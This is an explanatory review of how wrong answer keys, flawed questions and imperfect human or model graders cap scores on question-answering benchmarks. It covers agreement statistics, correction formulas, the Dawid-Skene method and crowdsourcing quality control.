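# How Annotation Errors and Unreliable Graders Limit Scores on Question-Answering Benchmarks

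## How a question-answering benchmark is scored and where people can err

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare computer systems. A system's score is usually the percentage of questions it gets right. The answers that count as right are the benchmark's answer key, also called the gold answers. A grader, either a person or a program, compares each response with the key. Answer keys contain mistakes, and so does grading, so a system that answered every question correctly would still score below 100 percent. That system's expected score is the benchmark's ceiling.

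Graders can disagree even about a simple factual question. In 1999 the question-answering contest at TREC-8, the eighth Text REtrieval Conference, included a question about when the people of Paris stormed the Bastille. Some assessors accepted "July 14", others accepted "1789", and all accepted the full date. They differed over how much of the date an answer must contain, so whether a system got credit for "1789" depended on who graded it.

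### From question to score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A human annotator, called an "AI trainer" in the paper, wrote each question, supplied the answer and linked a web page that supported it. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Trainers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", so that the question specified how precise the answer should be. Another trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

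Other benchmarks rely on crowdworkers, people who write questions, answers or judgments for a fee per task, with little training. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $9 an hour to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answers in the text. Other workers later gave their own answers to the test questions, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes.

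An expert, by contrast, has recognized knowledge of the subject or of the annotation guidelines. The kind of expertise needed depends on the question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) re-checked suspicious questions from nine benchmarks, with two licensed medical professionals reading the medical ones and a native speaker reading the Thai ones. A systematic re-check like this is called an audit.

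Many benchmarks reuse questions from earlier ones, along with any errors in them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 43.3 percent included new questions written by hand, 42.6 percent used data from earlier benchmarks and 31.2 percent included items generated by language models (a benchmark can mix sources). *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks whose makers had assumed the original answers were correct.

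The most common grading method is exact match, which accepts a response only if it equals an answer in the key, typically ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. If the key contains "July 14, 1789", exact match accepts "july 14 1789" but rejects "14 July 1789". Another method uses a model grader, a language model that grades the response using the question and the key. SimpleQA's model grader marks a response "correct" if it fully contains the listed answer, "incorrect" if it contradicts that answer, and "not attempted" if it does neither. Read literally, these definitions would make "1789" "not attempted" if the listed answer were the full date.

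Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match, 17.1 percent used model graders and 13.0 percent used human ratings. People now grade fewer benchmarks directly, but they still write many of the answer keys and check whether the automatic graders can be trusted. These checks measure a grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects.

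### Four faults that cost a correct system a point

A flawed question has no single defensible answer, because it is ambiguous or outdated, or lacks information that the reader needs. Wei and colleagues found SimpleQA questions that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) examined MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found an econometrics question that begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16" but does not include the equation. Even a system that knows econometrics perfectly can only guess which model the question refers to.

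A key error is a wrong listed answer to a sound question. Gema and colleagues describe MMLU items for which the original source gives B as the answer but the benchmark lists C. Some key errors are factual mistakes. Truong and colleagues cite an MMLU item whose "correct" option is that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise.

An incomplete key lists a right answer but omits others. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about Beijing's former name whose key contained "Peking" but not "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct. SimpleQA had a similar case despite its single-answer rule. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a key with only one of those years penalizes a system that gives the other.

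The remaining fault is a grader mistake, in which the question and key are both correct but the grader gives the wrong verdict. Truong and colleagues found one in a GSM8K problem about a boy who buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices to the cent. Model graders have trouble with other kinds of answers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's model grader judge the same responses ten times each and looked at those on which its verdicts varied most. One was about the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon, who could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913, according to the key. The response was three stars a minute, or 180 an hour. The key should specify whether that is close enough, so Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to numerical answers.

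An incomplete key can be hard to distinguish from a grader mistake. A workable rule is to ask whether the rejected response means the same as a listed answer. In the popsicle case, "$7.00" means the same as "$7", so the grader is at fault, even though the key could have listed both. "Jicheng" is a different name from "Peking", and a grader without outside knowledge could not be expected to connect them, so the key is at fault. In the Bastille case, some of the assessors were too lenient if "when" asks for a full date, but the question is flawed if "when" leaves the precision open.

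Systems also gain undeserved points from these faults. A system that repeats the textbook's mistake gets credit when the answer key contains the same mistake, and a lenient grader may pass a wrong answer that sounds authoritative.

### Agreement and kappa

Researchers often judge the quality of a key or a set of grades by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same label. The raw percentage can flatter them, since two people who labeled at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa is a family of measures that correct for this:

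kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, illustrate the calculation with two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart traces into abnormal and normal. The same counts work for two graders who accept or reject 20 answers:

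| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Grader A rejects | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The graders agree on 6 + 11 = 17 of the 20 answers, an observed agreement of 0.85. Grader A accepts 30 percent of the answers and grader B accepts 45 percent. If each had graded at random in those proportions, both would have accepted 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the answers and both would have rejected 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, for a chance agreement of about 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. This is Cohen's kappa; other versions define chance agreement differently.

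The correction has the largest effect when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose the two graders each reject one answer out of 20, but not the same one. They agree on 90 percent of the answers, but chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. This situation is common because strong systems produce mostly correct answers.

In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two authors judged 1,490 answers from 12 systems and disagreed on 202 (13.6 percent). Their kappa was 0.728, which implies that they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Most of the disputes came from questions that were ambiguous (the corporate tax rate in Great Britain), asked for a list (who dies in a certain film) or depended on the date (the latest series of a television show). A third annotator settled the disputed cases, a step known as adjudication. Neither percentage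 agreement nor kappa can show who was right, because two annotators who rely on the same mistaken web page will agree and both be wrong.

### Human baseline, agreement and ceiling

The human baseline, the score people get when they take the test themselves, depends heavily on who they are and how researchers combine their answers. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues took one crowdworker's answer to each question as the human response and used the other workers' answers as the answer key. Humans scored 77.0 percent by exact match, and most of the misses were differences of wording, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question because a single person's score probably understates human accuracy. According to *TyDi QA* (2020), pooling 25 annotators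 raised the estimate of human performance on the Natural Questions benchmark by around 15 points of F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

The best systems beat the human exact-match score by 8.3 points on the original SQuAD and by 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023).

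Systems can score above the level of agreement between annotators, although authors sometimes treat that level as an upper limit. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) describes the agreement among four people who labeled 168 images as a "human ceiling". Their average pairwise kappa was 0.531, but the model grader in the same study reached 0.729 against the majority view of the four, higher than the kappa between any two of them. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so it is a steadier target than any one annotator. For NQ-Open, a benchmark built from real Google searches, *AmbigQA* (2020) puts average annotator agreement on the test questions at 49.2 percent, largely because the questions are ambiguous, yet the best system in Kamalloo and colleagues' comparison scored 52.4 percent by exact match.

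The ceiling depends on the questions, the key and the grader, not on how well a particular person performs. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The model grader accepted 94.4 percent of the answers, which is a human baseline rather than the ceiling. They then read the 56 rejected answers. The grader had wrongly rejected 15 of them, and 13 were the trainer's own errors, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year. The other 28 exposed faults in the questions or the key. A trainer who had avoided the 13 trainer errors would have scored 95.7 percent with the same grader and 97.2 percent with a perfect one. The true ceiling may be lower, because the paper does not report a similar check of the 944 accepted answers, where the trainer and the key could share a mistake.

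The gap between the human baseline and the ceiling can be much wider. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, gave 40 questions to graduate researchers, who answered 82.5 percent correctly. They then reworked all 40 using the reference reasoning and confirmed every answer in the key, including those they had missed. This suggests a ceiling close to 100 percent, but the evidence is thin because the researchers followed the benchmark's own reasoning, and finding no errors in 40 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7 percent.

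The ceiling matters most when scores come near it. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and two systems score 96.0 and 96.5 percent. The five-question lead could come entirely from the higher-scoring system matching more of the wrong keys. Adding questions reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce this problem if 3 percent of the new keys are also wrong.

Errors in the answer key can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom in their GSM8K comparison before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. Bad keys can also hide models' weaknesses. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up parts of 15 benchmarks and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, which label errors had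 obscured.

A system can score above the ceiling, but that is a bad sign. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1 percent of its test labels are right, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. The paper points out that accuracy much above that figure would mean a system had learned to agree with the labelers' errors.

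## The arithmetic of a score ceiling

Suppose the answer key is wrong for a share e of a benchmark's questions and the grader never makes a mistake. A system that answers everything correctly gets the point wherever the key is right and loses it wherever the key is wrong:

ceiling = 1 − e

If the key is wrong on 6 percent of questions, the ceiling is 94 percent. Incomplete keys and flawed questions also lower it, though usually by less than their share of the benchmark. If 4 percent of questions have a second correct answer that the key omits, and the system gives that answer half the time, it loses 2 points. On a flawed multiple-choice question with four options, even an ideal system can only guess, and it picks the listed option a quarter of the time. If 4 percent of questions are flawed in this way, it loses 3 points on average.

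### Adding an imperfect grader

Now suppose the key is sound but the grader makes mistakes. Let a be the system's true accuracy, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader accepts a share Se of the correct answers and also lets through a share 1 − Sp of the wrong ones:

score = a × Se + (1 − a) × (1 − Sp)

For a fully correct system, a is 1, so the second term is zero and the ceiling is Se. Specificity does not affect the ceiling, because such a system gives no wrong answers. A system that answers every question wrong still scores 1 − Sp.

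An imperfect grader therefore overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. Its errors cancel out when a = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, which overstates accuracies below 75 percent and understates those above. The same grader shrinks a true lead of 10 points to 6, because the formula multiplies every difference in accuracy by Se + Sp − 1.

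When both the key and the grader are at fault, a correct system can earn points in two ways. On the soundly keyed questions the grader accepts its answers at the rate Se. On the wrongly keyed ones its answer conflicts with the key, and it gets the point only if the grader wrongly lets the answer through:

ceiling = (1 − e) × Se + e × (1 − Sp)

With 6 percent key errors, 95 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the ceiling is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.893 + 0.006, or 89.9 percent. The formula assumes that the grader is as likely to reject a correct answer that contradicts a bad key as it is to reject a wrong answer. A model grader with knowledge of the subject may accept more of these correct answers, which would raise the ceiling.

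The SimpleQA check described earlier fits this formula. With faults in 2.8 percent of the questions and a grader sensitivity of 98.4 percent, the first term alone, 0.972 × 0.984, gives the 95.7 percent found there.

### Scoring above the ceiling

To see how far a system can beat the ceiling by reproducing the key's mistakes, suppose that it answers all the soundly keyed questions correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on a share r of the others. Its score is

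(1 − e) × Se + e × [r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)]

With the same numbers as before, the score rises from 89.9 percent at r = 0 to about 92.5 percent at r = 0.5 and 95 percent at r = 1. A system that has memorized the key is at r = 1. A system trained on the web page that misled the annotator may also make the same mistake, even if it has never seen the benchmark.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of a problem. Either the ceiling estimate is too low, test labels have leaked to the system, or the ceiling and the score were computed with different scoring rules. Small excesses can also occur by chance, depending on which questions were chosen.

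### Recovering true accuracy from a score

Turning the grader formula around gives the true accuracy:

a = (score + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a system scores 85 percent with the grader above, its corrected accuracy is 0.75 / 0.85, or 88.2 percent.

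The size of the correction depends on the score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that judged whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. Where the model had found about 20 percent of pairs similar, the correction changed the figure by less than one point, because false positives and false negatives nearly cancel at that rate. A raw rate of 5 percent would fall to about 2 percent.

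The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, the method requires that J is not zero. In practice it breaks down well before that, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy:

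[score × (1 − score) / n + (1 − a)² × Sp × (1 − Sp) / m₀ + a² × Se × (1 − Se) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of graded answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that people checked to measure the grader. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 checked answers of each kind, the corrected 88.2 percent in the example above has a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 5 points. With the same sample sizes and true accuracy but a poor grader (65 percent sensitivity, 60 percent specificity, J = 0.25), the interval grows to about plus or minus 35 points.

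For a strong system, most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity estimate, so it helps to have people check more correct answers than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest first checking about ten of each, then dividing the remaining checks according to the error rates found.

A more serious problem arises when the grader treats different systems differently. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays valid on a new set of answers if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. If so, one measurement of the grader serves for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions Gemma was really 4.8 points better. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09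 on Gemma's:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared measurement of the grader | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate measurements | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse and produced a confidence interval that understated the uncertainty. PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in a human-checked sample for each model and uses the grader only to adjust it, so the estimate does not become unstable when J is small. Here it got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system before trusting any corrected comparison.

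The correction also fails if the grader gives no signal. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check on transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula then gives an estimate of zero defects or fewer.

Correcting perfectly for the grader's mistakes doesn't fix errors in the answer key. If 88.2 percent of a system's answers match the key and 6 percent of the keys are wrong, its accuracy on the questions with correct keys could be anywhere from about 87 percent, if it matches every wrong key, to about 94 percent, if it matches none. Finding the actual figure requires knowing which keys are wrong.

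### From agreement to accuracy

Researchers often have two people's verdicts on the same answers and no independent record of who was right. If the verdicts are yes or no, the two graders are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, then agreement alone reveals their accuracy q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

so q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

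The two judges in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues agreed on 86.4 percent of answers. On these assumptions, each judge was right about 92.7 percent of the time, and when they agreed they were right 99.4 percent of the time. The equation also has a second solution, an accuracy of 7.3 percent, because two judges who were each wrong 92.7 percent of the time would agree just as often. Ruling it out requires outside evidence that the judges are better than chance.

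A majority of three such graders is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 98.5 percent

With five graders the figure is 99.6 percent. This is the reasoning behind collecting several judgments and taking a vote.

With only two graders, the accuracy estimate depends on assuming that both are equally accurate. Their accuracies q₁ and q₂ satisfy (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1, so 86.4 percent agreement also fits one perfect grader and one who is right 86.4 percent of the time. Adding a third grader allows each accuracy to be estimated without that assumption. If A and B agree on 90 percent of answers and each agrees with C on 80 percent, the three equations have one better-than-chance solution, in which A and B are each 94.7 percent accurate and C is 83.5 percent accurate.

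### When graders share mistakes

The weakest of these assumptions is that graders make mistakes independently. Suppose every grader misjudges the same 5 percent of answers, perhaps because a popular website is wrong, while mistakes on the rest are independent. Two graders who agree 86.4 percent of the time are then each right 87.6 percent of the time, and a majority of three is right 93.4 percent of the time instead of 98.5. Adding more graders brings the majority's accuracy closer to 95 percent but never past it.

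Language models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each of the 1,000 items. If the models' errors had been independent, and each model had been as likely to err on easy items as on hard ones, their majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected under those assumptions. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

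A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between graders' errors, φ, into a number of effectively independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more similar models cannot raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, although that calculation draws labels at random from a pool and so treats the people as interchangeable. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity does not fully explain the low number, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

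More accurate graders are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models averaged 92 percent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was 93.3 percent accurate, compared with the 98.2 percent expected from three independent graders of the same accuracy. Choosing models from different companies made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a small open model gave a correlation of only 0.07.

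### Estimating each grader's accuracy without a key

A simple majority vote gives a careless grader the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They intended the method for medical records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for the method, uses anaesthetists' ratings of patients as an example.

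In the Dawid-Skene model, every item has a hidden true label, and each grader has a table showing how likely the grader is to give each label for each possible true label. For accept-or-reject grading, that table is the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The model assumes that graders make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024).

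The estimation starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and measures each grader against that guess. It then recalculates how likely each label is, giving more weight to graders who did well, and measures the graders again against the new probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing much.

In this example, five graders judge seven responses. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong responses, and that each response starts with a 50% probability of being correct. The last two columns give the estimated probability that each response is correct.

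| Response | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | no | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | 1.1% | 0.2% |
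| 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 69.7% | 98.8% |

A and B agree with the majority on six of the seven responses, and C, D and E agree with it on five. If the majority is treated as correct, the odds that a verdict is right are 6 to 1 for A and B and 5 to 2 for the others. The odds that response 7 is correct are then (6 × 6) / (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5), or about 2.3 to 1. This is a probability of 69.7 percent, so the majority verdict on that response is overturned after one round.

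The new probabilities raise the estimated accuracy of A and B to 94.7 percent and lower that of the others to 61.2 percent, so the probability for response 7 rises to 98.8 percent. Further rounds move the accuracy estimates toward 100 percent for A and B and toward 57 percent for the others. Seven responses are too few to conclude that A and B are perfect, and a real application needs many more.

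The example also shows how the method can go wrong. A and B gave identical verdicts throughout, so Dawid-Skene rates both as accurate. But the table would look the same if they were two versions of one language model that made the same mistakes. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), Dawid-Skene beats majority voting when annotators have different error patterns. Kohli's nine models often made the same errors. On the sentence task above, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than majority voting. On another task, choosing the likelier of two explanations, it beat majority voting by 0.8 points.

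With suitable graders, this kind of model is still more informative than an agreement figure because it estimates how reliable each label is. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) compare the two approaches on labels for word meanings and conclude that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for good data.

### Does agreement between annotators limit a system's score?

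A system can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, although many researchers have treated agreement between annotators as an upper bound. Suppose 80 percent of annotators would label an item "yes" and 20 percent "no". Two randomly chosen annotators agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system that always answers "yes" agrees with a random annotator 80 percent of the time, and almost always agrees with the majority of a large group. For any split p above one half, the system's advantage over a second annotator is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is never negative.

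Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulations. Two artificial annotators labeled items "yes" or "no" with a probability that depended on a number attached to each item. Each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. The researchers then trained a standard statistical model (logistic regression) on the pooled training labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. On F1, which combines the share of "yes" labels that are right with the share of true "yes" items they cover, the model scored 0.67 and the annotators 0.58. The model did better because it had averaged out the noise in the labels.

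In the second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the task harder for the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how consistent they were, hid from the model some of the information they used, and in half the settings added noise to the model's predictions. The model still came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations. All eight losses occurred where it lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven of them its predictions were also noisy.

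Agreement did correlate with model performance (0.48 in the first experiment), which may be why people still believe in a bound. That belief can waste effort. Richie and colleagues point to SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings whose creators collected new data partly because systems had reached the level of human agreement on older sets. Those older sets may still have had room for improvement.

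Real data show the same pattern, though less uniformly. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, replaced one human label per item with a language model's and measured whether agreement within the panel fell. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and a model passed if disagreement grew by at most a tenth. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. In many of those cases agreement rose, so the model agreed with the people more than they agreed with one another.

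*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It models an expert as a biased coin. If a share p of experts backs the majority label, another expert will match that label with probability p, so that expert's expected score is also p. The chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 items is about 1 in 60,000 at p = 0.6 and 99 percent at p = 0.9.

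In a test on 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists' votes served as the answer key and three other radiologists were the test-takers. The test-takers averaged 63 percent accuracy across findings where the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60 percent, and 95 percent where the five had been unanimous. Contested cases also hid differences in skill. The radiologists beat Gemini 3 at spotting support devices, such as implanted tubes, by 5 points on the contested X-rays and by 26 points on the unanimous ones.

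Elangovan and colleagues extend this to machines and argue that expected accuracy at p = 0.6 is 60 percent for any classifier. They suggest that results like those of Richie and colleagues are within the range of chance. This is unconvincing because the advantage in the simulations is an average over 100 runs and is far too consistent to be luck. The coin model predicts a human baseline because it describes a test-taker who answers like another expert from the same pool, so it doesn't apply to a system that reliably picks the more popular answer.

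When experts disagree, the highest score a system can expect may exceed the share of experts who hold the majority view. Suppose 60 percent of all radiologists would report a finding on an X-ray, and the answer key is the majority vote of five radiologists chosen at random. The key would match the majority view among all radiologists 68.3 percent of the time, so no system that sees only the image can expect to score higher. A sixth radiologist would match the key only 53.7 percent of the time. Asking more radiologists to vote would raise the system's limit toward 100 percent.

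A different limit applies when the key is a single annotator's label. The best strategy is then to give the most popular label every time, and the unavoidable error is 1 minus that label's share. If annotators split 70, 20 and 10 percent over three labels, the error is at least 30 percent. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gets a bound from the entropy H of the split, which measures in bits how unpredictable the label is:

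H ≤ h(error) + error × log₂(K − 1)

K is the number of possible labels, and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event whose probability is the error rate. For the 70-20-10 split, the label entropy H is 1.16 bits, which implies an error rate of at least 28.9 percent. The Fano bound is never stricter than the direct calculation, but it links this kind of scoring to methods that compare whole distributions of labels.

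But nobody knows the true split. Inoshita applied both bounds to GoEmotions, a set of texts labeled for emotion by an average of only 3.41 people each. If the population splits 80 to 20 on an item, three annotators will all agree about half the time, so the observed labels understate disagreement. Depending on the statistical method used to compensate, the unavoidable error with seven emotion categories ranged from 25.8 to 39.1 percent. The classifier tested had an error of 38.8 percent, so it may have had considerable room to improve, or none. After also allowing for careless labeling, the unavoidable share of its error could be from 38 to 103 percent. The only claim that held under every method and setting was that at least about 33 percent of the error was unavoidable.

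These limits make sense for emotions, where the system is meant to predict the population's opinion. For a factual question with one right answer, disagreement among annotators reflects their mistakes. If 30 percent of them give a wrong date, a system that gives the right date loses no points, as long as the answer key is correct.

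## How crowdsourcing and quality control produce wrong answer keys

Most wrong answer keys come from ordinary mistakes by the people who write the answers. The usual checks catch many careless mistakes but are much less effective against mistakes that several people are likely to make.

### Where the mistakes come from

Crowdworkers earn money per task, so careful work lowers their hourly pay. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) warn in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* that bad employers can turn a crowdsourcing platform into a "market for lemons", where fast work pays better than careful work. While recruiting people to rate summaries of articles for *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) found a worker who passed an entry test but then submitted most ratings in less time than a typical reader would need to finish the article.

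Question writers in a hurry can also produce repetitive questions. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and suspect that the writers had the wrong incentives. If the answers to such a series all come from one web page, errors on that page can put many wrong answers in the key.

Unclear instructions cause systematic errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits the labels of 400,000 documents, for which nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. Error-detection software was little help, because it flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, and a model trained on these labels learns the same mistakes. A question-answering project runs a similar risk if its instructions don't specify how precise an answer must be.

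In benchmarks such as SQuAD, workers answer by highlighting a span of text, and two careful workers may choose different boundaries. *Answer Quality Aware Aggregation for Extractive QA Crowdsourcing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from NewsQA, a benchmark built from CNN articles. Workers' answers to the question "Plastic was found across thousands of miles of what" included "waste", "great pacific garbage patch that stretches" and "of the pacific ocean", and the last became the key. Exact match usually ignores "the" but not "of", so a system that answers "the Pacific Ocean" gets no credit unless the key also lists a version without "of".

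Some workers lack the knowledge the task requires. Training helps, but few projects report any. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which used human annotators or checkers. Of the papers with manual annotation, only 18 percent mentioned training. Just one mentioned training experts, who may know the subject well but not the project's rules.

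*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that labels taken from the web carry the errors of their source pages. Relying on one reputable source makes a key more consistent but does not remove this problem. FACTS Parametric, a set of factual questions described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so an undetected error in Wikipedia can end up in the key.

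### What the usual safeguards catch and miss

Qualification tests mainly screen out people who are not trying. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Still, 62 of them failed an attention check, which was a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 passed the whole test, and 12 of those completed a longer trial.

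The selected workers agreed with each other far more than unselected ones did. On a later rating task, their Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that uses the same scale) was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for workers who had skipped the selection. Their accuracy is much less clear. On a sample of 50 items, their ratings correlated with experts' ratings at only 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.83 on the same sample, so the experts' judgments were not just noise. The selected workers may have misunderstood the task in the same way.

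Organizers can keep testing workers during the real work by hiding control questions, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary items. Workers should not be able to tell the two apart, according to *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020). Control questions catch workers who stop paying attention, but a lenient threshold lets mediocre ones stay. Nangia and colleagues, for instance, removed workers whose accuracy on control questions fell below 50 percent. At that threshold, someone who is right only 60 percent of the time would have an 83 percent chance of passing a check of ten questions.

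Control questions are also hard to use when workers write the questions themselves, because there is no single correct question to compare theirs with. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) notes that such open-ended work may need manual checks afterwards.

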